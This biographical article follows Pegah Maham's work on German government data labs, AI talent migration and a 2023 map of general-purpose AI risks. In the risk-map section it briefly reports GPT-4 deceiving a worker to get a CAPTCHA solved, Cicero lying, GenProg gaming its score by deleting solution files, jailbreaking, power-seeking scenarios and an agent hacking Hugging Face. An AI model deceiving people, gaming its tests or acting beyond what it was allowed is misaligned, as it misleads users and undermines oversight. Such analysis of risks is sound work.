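# Pegah Maham: from data science at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung to AI policy at Google DeepMind

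## Education and the building of a data science team, to 2022

Pegah Maham is a data scientist who works on public policy for artificial intelligence (AI). They led data science and AI work at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), a non-profit think tank in Berlin now called interface, and later joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to work on policy for the most capable AI models. Over the few years their published work spans, European policymakers turned from using data science inside government to regulating general-purpose AI, models on which other developers can build many different products. Maham wrote on both subjects, starting with a guide for government data teams, followed by a study of where Germany's AI doctoral students come from and where they go, and a map of nine risks from general-purpose AI. In joining Google DeepMind, Maham also moved from an organisation that generally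 avoids funding from technology companies to a company that builds general-purpose AI models.

SNV began in 2008, after the financial crisis, in the belief that government, business, universities and civil society had to work together on large problems. In 2015 it turned to technology and society. The reason given on interface's *about us* page is that technologists can earn ten times as much in the private sector as in the public one, so public bodies struggle to keep up, and companies and industry groups too often fill the gap. The organisation's money comes from public institutions, charitable foundations, research organisations and, to a very limited extent, businesses, but it refuses support from companies directly affected by its proposals. To work on a problem, its staff look for people who know how to solve it, whether in the state, a company, an NGO or a university, and give skill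 more weight than seniority. They test and revise their proposals with these people in workshops, brief politicians and take part in parliamentary hearings.

On 31 January 2024 Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (2024) announced that it would change its name to interface within a few months. It wanted to grow from a German into a European think tank, and to have a name that its international readers could pronounce more easily. The think tank has since confirmed that the change took place that year. Everything Maham published there up to 2023 came out under the old name.

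Neither SNV's pages on Maham's work nor *Pegah Maham*, DLD's speaker biography for a 2023 AI summit, lists a degree or an earlier employer. Maham was speaking in public for SNV by May 2021. In July 2022 their title was lead data scientist, and by 2023 it was project director for artificial intelligence and data science.

### Quantitative methods in a qualitative think tank

In July 2021 Maham gave a talk at the AI Campus about building a data science unit in a "previously only qualitatively working think tank", in the words of the notice for Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *AI Campus Community Event*. Qualitative research relies on interviews, expert discussion and close reading, while data science uses code and statistics to find patterns in large bodies of data. The talk was about organisation as much as method, since a data specialist at such a think tank depends on colleagues who have never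 worked with one. Maham returned to this difficulty a year later in the guide for ministries.

Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) wanted data science methods for questions that its staff could not settle by talking to experts. Its *Data Science* page gives three examples: how well social networks' policies work against disinformation, how error-prone and possibly discriminatory certain AI systems are, and how active particular interest groups are in international negotiations. The team drew on patent databases, job platforms, conference papers, large collections of text and its own surveys. It used network analysis to map connections between actors in a field, and automated text analysis to turn documents into countable data. It also used cluster analysis to group similar items in large data sets, time series to show trends, and econometric methods to test hypotheses. Stiftung Mercator, a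 private German foundation, funded the programme.

Some of these questions are harder to answer than others. Counting how often a lobby group appears in the records of a negotiation is fairly simple, but finding a policy's effect on disinformation requires a comparison with what would have happened without the policy, which more data alone does not provide. SNV described the aim modestly, as testing assumptions and finding new questions alongside the older kind of work.

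Much of Maham's public speaking in these two years was about measuring AI. In May 2021 they sat on a panel about observing AI in work and society, at a conference of the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs and the think tank Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft. In August 2022, according to the event list on Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Data Science* page, they gave a talk on how data science can help monitor AI trends and why that matters for security policy. Governments have few official statistics on how fast a technology is spreading or which country is ahead in it. Patents, job advertisements and conference papers are a partial substitute, because companies and researchers produce them anyway, but they underrepresent firms that keep their work secret. Maham's study of doctoral students, which followed soon after, used this approach.

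On 1 June 2022 SNV and CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, publicly launched the European Policy Data Science Network for researchers at think tanks, NGOs and public institutions. According to CEPS's *Celebrating the launch of the European Policy Data Science Network* (2022), such organisations had only begun to discover data science and lacked best practices, training and a professional community. The network was open to anyone who used code to collect, analyse or visualise data for policy work, including beginners. Members were to meet several times a year to compare successes and failures and to train one another in subjects such as web scraping (collecting data from websites automatically) and the legal questions it raises.

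By then Maham was also working on data science in government. On 31 May 2022 they gave the opening talk to a new working group on data literacy at the Stifterverband, a German association that promotes education and science. In July they discussed the Dutch experience with Henk de Ruiter, who headed risk management and intelligence at UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency. The Netherlands already had government data teams, and Germany was about to get its own. The announcement for Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Data Science in Politik und Verwaltung* lists what a German audience wanted to know about such teams: how they work, what risks they bring, and how they fit into a ministry's existing structure.

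### A guide for the German data labs

The federal government's data strategy of January 2021 called for a data lab in every federal ministry and in the Chancellery. A data lab is a team of data specialists inside a ministry or public authority that builds data tools for its policy and administrative work. The money for the labs came from the European Union's pandemic recovery fund, as Ruge, Kupi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auf dem Weg zur evidenzbasierten Politik* ("Towards evidence-based policy"), a study for the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS. Maham and Wang (2022), in *Data Science for Public Policy*, instead treat the budget as part of the strategy, and put it at around €240 million up to 2024. It amounted to €15 million for each of 16 labs, available until the end of 2024, a deadline that later caused a good deal of trouble.

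When the labs started, Germany already had strong economic forecasting and good models for simulating the effects of tax and benefit changes, but much of that capacity was in research institutes outside the federal government, according to Brookings' *Institutionalizing Data Analysis in German Federal Governance*. Capacity inside the ministries was weaker. A survey by the education and research ministry found 79 AI systems in use and 190 pilots and research projects. Almost none of the 79 had undergone an algorithmic risk assessment, and several ministries seemed not to understand what such an assessment was.

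Maham and Andy Wang published their guide on 21 October 2022. Its main rule is that data science in government should never be an end in itself. A team should think about who will use a product, and what difference it will make to them, from the first brainstorming to the final evaluation. The guide follows a data product through four phases:

- ideation, in which the team looks for problems that data could help with
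- prioritisation, in which it chooses among them
- implementation, in which it builds the product
- evaluation, in which it checks what the product achieved

Each of these chapters has a list of do's and don'ts, and a last chapter deals with hiring.

Maham and Wang expected that data teams would not always find colleagues in their own organisation who wanted to work with them, and that rigid administrative processes and the state's high standards of transparency would limit what they could do. They also thought that data scientists in government carry a special responsibility, because their work can affect large parts of the population for a long time, and an undetected bias in a data set can harm whole groups of people. Besides having technical skill, a government data scientist has to translate a political or administrative problem into something that data can address, and explain the result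 to people without technical training.

They warned that recruiting would be hard because a lab needs an unusual mix of skills and competes with private employers. They advised ministries to make the posts more attractive through exchange and professional development across organisations, and to look for candidates who care about the public good and are interested in the social setting of their work.

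### What became of the labs

Ruge and colleagues interviewed ministry staff and the heads of 14 of the 16 labs at the end of 2023. They do not cite Maham and Wang's guide, and it is unknown whether any lab used it. Their interviews are still the best available check on the guide's advice, though most of the evidence is what lab heads said about their own labs when they needed to justify further funding.

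KIRAS, an AI research assistant, illustrates the four phases. The environment ministry's lab was building it to help officials answer *Kleine Anfragen*, the written questions that members of parliament put to the government. Many ministries had the same idea at once, because they all receive these questions regularly and answering them is laborious.

Some labs had adopted a fixed procedure for choosing among ideas. A unit sends in a structured request, and the lab sorts it by feasibility, novelty, potential to influence political decisions, and whether other parts of the federal government could reuse the result. The lab then meets the unit and checks its own capacity before work starts. There is no record of how the environment ministry's lab ranked KIRAS, but KIRAS would have done well on reuse, since other labs were already adapting it to their own needs.

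During implementation, the lab gave access to a core group of 40 officials from different departments, who tested early versions and suggested improvements. For evaluation, it asked these officials how useful they found its applications, using several criteria. This is close to Maham and Wang's recommendation to involve users throughout. It is also a weak measure, because officials who helped build a tool may well rate it favourably, and their opinions do not show whether parliament got better or faster answers.

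By the time of the interviews, the labs had identified nearly 100 use cases. One of the resulting products was a migration dashboard, run by the Federal Statistical Office for the interior ministry, which helps authorities plan housing and integration for refugees. All 16 German states and two thirds of the districts were using it. The development ministry's lab had tested a staff chatbot in ten units.

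Maham and Wang were too pessimistic on one point, at least for these labs. Several teams asked people in the departments what they needed, and some found more demand than they could handle. The development ministry's lab turned one such request into a working application in three hours.

They were right about the administration. Most government data sources carry a restricted classification by default, which rules out processing them in a public cloud. One lab head estimated that building something in a protected government environment takes about 25 times as long and costs about 25 times as much as in an open one, so that lab worked only with open data. Budget rules were so hard to follow that another lab employed people with a background in public finance law to help it spend its money properly and on time.

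The rule that data science should not be an end in itself was the hardest to keep. With funding due to run out, many labs chose quick, visible projects over slow work on data infrastructure. One interviewee admitted that these small tools soon go out of date because someone has to enter the data by hand. Tools that use language models, the technology behind chatbots, attracted the most attention inside the ministries, although the same lab could often have helped with a dashboard or a simple rule-based program. Maham and Wang had told data teams to focus on users and impact, but Ruge and colleagues describe a funding arrangement that rewarded the teams for visibility. A guide addressed to the teams could not have changed that arrangement.

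The same uncertainty made the labs hard to evaluate. They could not show that they had improved officials' data skills because nobody had measured those skills beforehand. Labs that wanted numbers counted what they could, such as the 100 to 200 people who joined each of the development ministry's webinars. Some labs rejected indicators altogether. One lab head did not dare set goals for the coming year because they might soon have to advise the whole team to apply for jobs elsewhere.

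Recruiting went better than Maham and Wang had feared. Few labs complained of a lack of suitable applicants, and in some cases about 900 people applied for ten posts. Fixed-term contracts and slow hiring procedures were larger obstacles. Maham and Wang's advice on whom to look for held up well, since lab heads attributed the high numbers partly to applicants who wanted to help change the administration and would accept lower pay to do so. The teams had between five and 14 members, few of them lawyers, and the heads came from different fields, including astrophysics and aerospace technology. The exchange across organisations that Maham and Wang had suggested also took place, through a working group of the lab heads and an informal network in which staff shared code and ideas between ministries.

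In June 2024 Ruge and colleagues thought it too early to judge the labs' long-term effect, and warned that many ministries' labs faced closure before they had fully developed. The programme did survive in some form. OECD's *Datalabs* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI policies, listed it as active in December 2025, with the interior ministry responsible. The entry gives no budget or staff figures, so it doesn't show how many of the 16 teams stayed intact after the recovery money ended.

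## Tracking where Germany's AI doctoral students go, 2022 to 2023

In December 2022, Maham and four colleagues at SNV published a study of where AI doctoral students at German universities come from and where they work afterwards. The co-authors were Wiebke Denkena, Laurenz Hemmen, Anna Semenova and Stefan Heumann, a political scientist on SNV's managing board. An English edition followed in January 2023. According to its author note, Maham has master's degrees in statistics from Humboldt University of Berlin and in data science from the London School of Economics, and worked as a data scientist at a renewable energy start-up before starting to build SNV's data science team in 2020.

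The two editions address different gaps. *Deutschland als KI-Standort* ("Germany as an AI location"; Maham, Heumann and colleagues, 2022), written for German readers, started from the federal government's 2018 AI strategy. The government had promised to attract and keep the world's best AI researchers, and set aside €3 billion for the strategy and later another €2 billion. Four years on, the debate about the strategy's success still relied on individual cases and opinions. When members of parliament from the liberal FDP asked about a net outflow of AI researchers, the government replied that it had no exact statistics on how many worked in Germany, because there was no shared definition of AI. *AI Talent Flows in Germany* (Maham, Heumann and colleagues, 2023), written for international readers, argued that the debate on AI and geopolitics concentrated on the United States and China. Europe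 appeared in that debate as a regulator or as a place where the two superpowers compete, and few people had measured Europe's own AI capabilities.

### From conference papers to LinkedIn profiles

The team identified AI researchers by their conference papers, which avoided the problem of defining AI. It chose 13 international conferences in fields such as machine learning, computer vision and language processing. Using a public ranking tool, it found 3,796 people worldwide who had published about a dozen or more papers at them between January 2012 and August 2022. The tool's information on employers was often out of date, so the team looked up all 3,796 by hand instead of relying on its country filter. It found 111 who worked in Germany, almost half of them in Saarbrücken, Munich and Tübingen. The team could identify doctoral students for 90 of the 111. Most of the other 21 worked in companies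 or had only recently finished their own doctorates.

In 2022, the team found the names of 893 students on university and personal websites. To find earlier students, it collected 806 names from the Internet Archive's 2015 and 2018 copies of these sites. Because 142 people were on both lists, the total was 1,557. The team then searched LinkedIn for all of them and found 898 profiles, or 58%.

Many profiles were incomplete. Of the 898 people, 439 had finished their doctorates, 396 of those named a current employer, and 305 of those also gave their first degree. The study can trace only these 305 people from first degree through a German doctorate to a job.

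This approach needed no official statistics and followed individuals from one career stage to the next. But the team chose the supervisors by where they worked in 2022, so a professor who left Germany in 2019 is missing from the list, along with the students they supervised before leaving. If such students are more likely than others to go abroad, the study underestimates departures.

### Arrivals and departures

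Of the 727 current and former students whose first degree was known, 53% had earned it outside Germany. India accounted for 9%, China for 7%, Iran for 5% and Russia for 3%. The other 26 EU countries together accounted for 9%, which surprised Maham and colleagues because the EU spends a good deal on cooperation between its AI researchers. They compared the 53% with two other shares of international doctoral students: about 12% across all subjects, according to the German Academic Exchange Service, and 64% in AI-related subjects in the United States.

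Many of these students had come to Germany before the doctorate. Of 833 people who listed a master's degree, 68% had earned it at a German university, so a large part of the recruiting happens at master's level. The share of doctoral students with a foreign first degree varied greatly by city, at almost 80% in Saarbrücken and about half in Munich.

After the doctorate, 63% of the 396 graduates with a known employer worked in Germany. Another 52 were in the United States, 27 in Switzerland and 21 in the United Kingdom. These three countries employed a quarter of the graduates, although each had supplied 1% or less of the students. Switzerland employed slightly more of them than the 26 EU countries other than Germany combined. Few graduates with Indian, Chinese or Iranian first degrees had returned to those countries.

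About 80% of the graduates in the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom worked for companies. The main employers were large US technology firms: Meta, Amazon, Apple and Google in the United States, Google in Switzerland, and Meta and DeepMind, which Maham later joined, in the United Kingdom. The four most common employers employed 58% of the graduates in the United States and 72% in Switzerland, but only 28% in Germany, where jobs were spread across many more organisations. Amazon was also a leading employer in Germany, so the 63% who stayed in the country include people working for a US company.

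The finding that attracted most attention was the difference between graduates with foreign and German first degrees. According to the English edition, 46% of the first group had left Germany, against 31% of the second. These percentages don't match the study's own mobility table, which lists 305 graduates with a known first degree and a known employer, 199 of them still in Germany:

| First degree | Graduates with a known employer | Still in Germany | Left | Left, as published |
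|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 153 | 113 | 40 (26%) | 31% |
| Abroad | 152 | 86 | 66 (43%) | 46% |

Reproducing the published figures requires counting another 17 graduates, who listed no current employer, as having left. Nothing in the table suggests that they had. The study excludes such people from its overall figure of 63%. Excluding them throughout lowers both departure rates but widens the gap between the groups from 15 to 17 percentage points, so the main finding holds. If the graduates are treated as a random sample, the margin of error on that gap is about ten points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

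Most leavers in both groups went to the United States, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, including 46 of the 66 with foreign first degrees and 30 of the 40 with German ones. The groups differed most in the share working in the United States. Some 16% of all graduates with a foreign first degree worked there, about twice the share among those with a German one, and Indian-trained graduates made up almost a third of that group.

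### A stepping stone or a middle power?

Science|Business' *Study shows how Germany gains* (2023), a news report for readers in research policy, described Germany as a stepping stone for many international students. It repeated the study's comparison with the United States, where 82% of top international AI graduates remained five years after their doctorates, according to 2019 research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank. In Germany, 54% remained after an average of only three years, or 57% excluding people whose employer was unknown. The gap is large, though the two studies drew their samples differently. In the German edition, Maham and colleagues found it unsurprising that Germany did worse than the world's strongest AI country, and thought a comparison with France or the United Kingdom would be more informative.

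The German edition also proposed an interpretation that the English one leaves out. Germany might be a *Mittelmacht*, a middle power, which attracts young researchers from Asia and Eastern Europe, trains them, and then loses many of the best to the leading AI countries. The authors called this a hypothesis and asked for more research. Their data fit the part about Asia well but the part about Eastern Europe less well, since 3% of the students came from Russia and most of those from other EU countries had studied in Italy or Greece. The study also did not measure whether the best people leave. It selected professors by their publications but did not compare the publications of graduates who left with those of graduates who stayed.

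Figures for single countries need even more caution because the groups are so small. About 70% of the 14 graduates with a Chinese first degree had left Germany, and about 80% of the 12 with an Iranian first degree had stayed. One person moving into or out of Germany would change either figure by seven or eight percentage points. Of the ten Chinese-trained graduates who left, at most three could have been in China.

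The largest source of doubt is the reliance on LinkedIn, because people who keep a profile may differ from those who don't. The team tested for this in one respect. It used commercial software to guess a country of origin from the names of the 830 people whose first degree it did not know, added these guesses to the 727 known cases, and got a similar ranking of countries. This test is fairly weak because a surname doesn't show where someone studied, particularly in a country with many citizens of immigrant descent, and because the known cases make up almost half of the combined data, which pulls the new ranking towards the original one.

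The study included no such test for destinations and employers. If people in companies use LinkedIn more than academics do, the study overstates the private sector's share. The mobility table hints that missing information affects the results. Only 55% of graduates who named an employer but no first degree were in Germany, compared with 65% of those who gave both.

The findings are also limited by time, since the graduates had finished only three years earlier on average. The German edition predicted that more of them would leave over time. That is plausible, but some young academics go abroad for a first research post and come back, so the share in Germany could also recover.

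### interface's later research

Stiftung Mercator paid for the doctoral study as part of SNV's data science programme. Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung funded a larger successor, which was to investigate why AI specialists come to Germany and Europe and why they leave. The foundation's *The strengths and weaknesses of the German and European AI ecosystem* lists a grant of €1,349,000 from October 2023 to September 2027, with Maham as the person involved at SNV. People other than Maham wrote the successor's main publications on migration, at first including Hemmen from the original team.

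These publications cover a much broader group than the students of 90 leading researchers. *Where is Europe's AI workforce coming from?* (Hemmen and Pal, 2024) uses LinkedIn data, which classes anyone with at least two AI skills on their profile or a job in an AI occupation as an AI worker. By this definition, 45% of AI workers in Germany had a foreign first degree. In the first five months of 2024, more AI workers moved to Germany than left, although many went to the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The OECD also lists a net gain in AI skills through migration among Germany's achievements.

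A net gain is compatible with the doctoral study, which records people who leave after a German doctorate but not those who earn one elsewhere and then move to Germany. Germany can lose over 40% of its foreign-trained doctoral graduates and still gain AI workers overall. Because the study covers only one small, highly trained group, it does not show whether the country as a whole suffers a brain drain. The same three destinations also appear in a different population, which makes it less likely that they were an accident of the original sample.

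In 2025 the think tank, now called interface, changed its method. *Technical Tiers* (2025) divided AI workers into non-technical staff, software and data professionals, and specialists in deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. In *Talent in, Talent out*, Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni (2026) applied these categories to profiles from Revelio Labs, a company that collects public career data. A language model sorted the profiles, and its classifications matched human judgement on 80 of 100 test profiles. Germany had more than 17,000 people in the most specialised category. The share of all AI workers in Germany with a German degree rose from 46% in 2024 to 49.8% in 2025. For the first time in the period covered, more AI workers were moving from the United States to Europe than in the other direction, so the American pull that Maham and colleagues observed in 2022 may have weakened.

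The rise in German-trained workers is hard to interpret because the figures differ more between data sources than from one year to the next. Hemmen and Pal's figure implies that about 55% had a German first degree in 2024, nine points more than in the Revelio data for the same year. In *Germany's AI Divide*, Pal and Schneider (2026) analysed about 117,000 AI workers in Germany and found the highest share of foreign first degrees in Berlin, at 38%. The national share must therefore be lower, but the April brief, which used the same September 2025 data, allows for a share of about 50%. The two briefs may treat profiles with no recorded degree differently.

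Pal and Schneider also found that foreign-trained workers concentrate in Berlin's start-up economy. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the state with the largest economy, they make up less than a quarter of AI workers. But the data could not track individuals between employers or states, and the brief does not establish whether Germany keeps the people it attracts. The doctoral study is better designed to answer that question, despite its small sample of 305 careers.

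This research has not yet established why people leave. Maham and colleagues had no data on motives and recommended interviews and surveys. Pal and Schneider suggest that language requirements in industrial workplaces and the difficulty of settling in may be barriers. Some evidence comes from the *International Mobility Panel of Migrants in Germany (IMPa)*, a survey by IAB, the Federal Employment Agency's research institute. Among immigrants who had left Germany, 32% gave burdensome bureaucracy as a reason, and 53% would have liked to stay longer or for good. But the survey covers immigrants of every kind, and a computer scientist with an offer from Google in Zurich may have left for different reasons.

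## Mapping the risks of general-purpose AI for European policymakers, 2023

In 2023 Maham moved from studying the people who build AI to studying the models. On 20 July, Maham and Sabrina Küspert published *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023), a policy brief that maps nine risks for policymakers. The author note lists Maham's interests as measuring and forecasting AI progress and its risks, and governing AI through regulation and technical standards.

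The subject had become urgent in Brussels, where the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft focused on AI systems with a particular purpose. Then ChatGPT, which people could use for many purposes, reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. By June 2023, both the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament wanted rules that applied directly to general-purpose models.

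Maham was also working with VDE, a German engineering association, on trust labels for fairness and robustness. VDE modelled these on the energy labels for household appliances, with a product receiving a grade from A to G in each of several categories (VDE, 2022). *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, a VDE specification, sets out the criteria. Its fairness criteria include working conditions in the supply chain and ecological sustainability. VDE still used these criteria in 2026, though it is unclear which parts Maham worked on. Such grades suit products with a known use, but general-purpose models are much harder to test because they have no single use.

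Küspert came to the subject from Boston Consulting Group, where she had helped set up a worldwide practice on responsible AI. She was a fellow at SNV during a stay at the University of Oxford. In February 2023, *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023) examined what it means for the AI Act whether developers offer a model through an online interface or release it openly. The risk map cites this work repeatedly. Küspert later negotiated the AI Act for the Commission as a seconded expert, according to the Bennett School's *Sabrina Küspert*, and then became a policy officer at the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

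Seven weeks after the brief appeared, Maham spoke at the DLD AI Summit in Munich on a panel about the state of generative AI in Europe. DLD's *The European AI Ecosystem* lists the other speakers as Daniel Gillblad of AI Sweden, Alexander Ilic of the ETH AI Center and Nicolas Miailhe of the think tank The Future Society. Andreas Liebl of the German initiative appliedAI moderated.

### Why the models are hard to govern

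General-purpose models are neural networks whose internal calculations are hard to interpret, even for their developers, so developers cannot fully predict what a model will do. Testing helps only partly, because a model accepts practically unlimited combinations of text and images, and one that behaves well in one case may still behave badly in similar ones.

Tests can also miss abilities that become visible only when someone retrains the model on special data, finds a better way to phrase the task, or connects the model to tools such as a browser. Asking a model to reason step by step, for instance, allowed it to solve mathematical problems it had previously failed. An assessment before release may therefore understate what users later get the model to do.

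Developers had also begun to build systems that plan and carry out several steps with little supervision. AutoGPT, an open-source program that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, could draw up, revise and execute a plan. It was still very limited, and Maham and Küspert wrote that no system had yet shown genuine agency. They worried that people would reduce human oversight before such systems were reliable enough.

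Flaws in a model also carry over into the applications that other developers build on it. These developers usually lack the information and access to repair the model. Maham and Küspert estimated that there were potentially thousands of such applications, extrapolating from a market list they cite, which had grown from 300 applications in January 2023 to more than 800 in July.

Progress had also been faster than experts predicted. In 2021, professional forecasters expected AI to reach 13% accuracy on a set of mathematical problems by mid-2022, but it reached 50%. All the forecasts in the brief underestimated AI progress, and Maham and Küspert did not look for ones that overestimated it, so their examples show that large errors happen but not how often. That is enough for their argument, because a law takes years to negotiate and apply, and an error that large could make the law outdated before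 it takes effect.

### Risks from unreliability

The map divides the risks into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks because solving one problem leaves the others in place. Criminals could still misuse a perfectly reliable model, and its success could concentrate economic power.

Models learn to discriminate and reproduce stereotypes from their training data, much of which comes from the internet. Only 7% of doctors in images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, appeared to be women, compared with 39% of doctors in the United States. A biased model can affect more job applicants than a biased employer can, because many companies may use the same model.

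Misinformation and privacy violations are the next risk. A model can invent something that sounds authoritative, or repeat private information from its training data. Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific work, after three days because it made up facts, formulas and articles. Better models could make this worse, because people who trust the answers stop checking them.

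Accidents can happen when someone connects an unreliable model to the real world. An industrial robot might fail to recognise a worker, or a model that manages a power grid might cause a blackout. Competition may push companies or countries to use an unreliable model if it performs better than the alternatives most of the time. In 2023 nobody had deployed general-purpose models in critical large-scale settings, so Maham and Küspert extrapolated from smaller incidents, such as threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to users.

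Some accidents start with an unusual input. Certain strings of characters made ChatGPT give bizarre answers to questions it normally handled well. In other cases, a system achieves the goal its developers set, but in a way they did not want. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty code, was scored on how closely its output matched sample solutions. It deleted the solution files and produced nothing, which counted as a perfect match. A system that doses medication might similarly learn to give a surge just in time for each measurement instead of keeping the level stable. Maham and Küspert present GenProg as a case of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. But GenProg uses an evolutionary method and is not a general-purpose model, so it illustrates this kind of failure but is weak evidence about models such as GPT-4.

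Their argument about catastrophic risk builds on such badly specified goals. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and more control over other people. An advanced model might therefore seek power to achieve a harmless-sounding goal, and manipulate or threaten people along the way. Maham and Küspert take this reasoning from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, among others. They write that growing capability and autonomy raise concerns about catastrophic and even existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival. They give no probability, and acknowledge that the evidence was limited to early experiments.

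Two of their examples involve deception. During an evaluation, GPT-4 pretended to be a person with a visual impairment to get an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots off websites. Cicero, Meta's model for the strategy game Diplomacy, explained a ten-minute outage by claiming to have been on the phone with a girlfriend. These cases show that models can produce convenient falsehoods, but not that they seek power, which the catastrophic scenario requires. The brief also mentions that researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, had tested models for a desire for power and wealth, but does not give the results.

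### Misuse and systemic risks

People can misuse a model without building one themselves, by downloading an open model, stealing one, or getting around a commercial model's safeguards with carefully worded requests (jailbreaking).

In cyber crime, models make fraud cheaper and more convincing. A criminal can use one to write a personalised email and build the fake bank website the email links to. Maham and Küspert were less sure about attacks on computer systems themselves. People had already used ChatGPT to help write malicious software, but such software was cheap and available anyway.

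Biosecurity threats arise because a model could give untrained people access to expert knowledge. The brief's most striking example is a drug discovery model that proposed highly toxic molecules within hours. It fits the category poorly because it concerns chemical weapons and the model is not general-purpose. A more relevant example is a system based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that planned and carried out scientific experiments.

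Politically motivated misuse covers disinformation and surveillance. A Russian organisation that targeted the 2016 US presidential election had a budget of more than $1 million a month, and language models could let smaller groups run similar campaigns. Models that can interpret context and irony could also help a government monitor many more people than human censors can.

In the map, systemic risks are those that come from concentrated development and rapid adoption of AI. One is the centralisation of economic power. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so they decide who gets access and on what terms. The brief names Meta, Microsoft with its partner OpenAI, and Alphabet with Google DeepMind.

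Another risk is ideological homogenisation. Developers train models to follow certain values, and a few sets of values then reach people around the world. When Maham asked ChatGPT why rent caps were bad, it listed reasons against them, but when asked why they were good, it gave arguments on both sides. One pair of questions is weak evidence. The brief also cites a study in which ChatGPT's answers to a German voting-advice questionnaire came closest to the Green party's in repeated trials. Letting users choose a model's values would make models less uniform, but could leave each user in an echo chamber.

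The last of the nine risks is that society adapts too slowly. When ChatGPT appeared, many schools and universities quickly banned it because they feared plagiarism and struggled to tell students' work from the model's.

### The case against self-governance

Maham and Küspert concluded that a strong AI Act was essential but could not deal with all these risks alone. They suggested adding education programmes for decision-makers and the public, redistributive policies, industrial policy, research funding and international agreements. These suggestions are the least developed part of the brief, which lists them without discussing their cost or which risks each would address.

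The argument about companies is stronger. A model's developers may be the only ones who can reduce some of its risks, because only they have enough information about its training, access to the technology and expertise. But much of the harm would fall on users, other companies and society, and a developer that governs itself may neglect it. Maham and Küspert therefore wanted legal duties for the companies that can fix the problems. Regulators would still depend on those companies for much of the information they need. The Parliament's proposal to involve independent experts in evaluations would help, but the brief does not discuss how public authorities would find enough of them.

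### Overlaps and omissions

Maham and Küspert acknowledge that the categories overlap. Biased training data, for example, can also worsen economic inequality. Under both misinformation and slow social adaptation, they mention the death of a man who had talked intensively with a chatbot for six weeks.

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that an OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. This incident is harder to classify because the map puts attacks on computer systems under misuse by malicious actors, but here the models acted on their own, which fits the category of accidents. Sorting risks by cause is still useful, because catching criminals doesn't make a model reliable, but a regulator also has to prepare for the same harm from different causes.

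The brief urges policymakers to weigh and prioritise risks but does not rank them by likelihood or severity, so biological weapons and disruption in schools get equal prominence. In 2023 there was too little evidence for precise estimates, but a rough ranking would have helped readers with limited time and money.

The map is also less comprehensive than its subtitle suggests. None of its nine risks covers environmental damage, although Maham and Küspert quote a Parliament proposal that would require developers to address it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed review of research, has a similar division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, though this does not show that it drew on the map. It includes environmental risks and treats privacy as a systemic risk, while the map lists privacy under unreliability. The 2026 edition states that its categories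 are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and that including a risk does not mean it is likely or severe.

Other researchers have used the map, and *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists it among its references. The map seems to have attracted little detailed criticism in print.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places direct obligations on providers of general-purpose models. Maham and Küspert had argued for such rules, but the Council and Parliament had proposed them before the brief appeared. There is no evidence that the map influenced the text, although Küspert took part in the negotiations.

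The Act also uses "systemic risk" differently. *Recital 110*, part of the explanatory text that precedes the law's articles, gives examples that mostly belong elsewhere on the map:

| Systemic risk in the Act's recital | Closest place on the risk map |
|---|---|
| Major accidents and disruption of critical sectors | Unreliability: accidents |
| Serious consequences for public health and safety | Misuse: biosecurity threats; unreliability: accidents |
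| Negative effects on democratic processes | Misuse: politically motivated misuse |
| False or discriminatory content | Unreliability: misinformation and discrimination |

According to the recital, systemic risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depends on misuse, reliability and autonomy. The Act's term "systemic risk" thus covers most of what the map divides into three categories. The recital's examples, which are not exhaustive, do not include market concentration, uniform values or job losses, all central to the map's own systemic category.

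Other parts of the Act cover some of the map's risks. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts job applications as a high-risk use, for instance. Later amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, so this protection against discrimination in hiring does not yet apply.

The details for general-purpose models are in a Code of Practice that the Commission received on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of the most advanced models, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

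The code is voluntary and creates no legal obligations of its own, but the Act's obligations bind companies whether or not they sign it. This is stricter than the self-governance that Maham and Küspert rejected, since companies must comply, though they can choose how. Prović, at their former think tank, argued in *From Code to Compliance* (2025) that the code's success would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it.

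The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them for new models a year later. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

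On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk as the Act defines it. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office opened a reporting channel for downstream providers. They can now report a developer that fails to meet its obligations, though the channel does not enable them to repair a flawed model.

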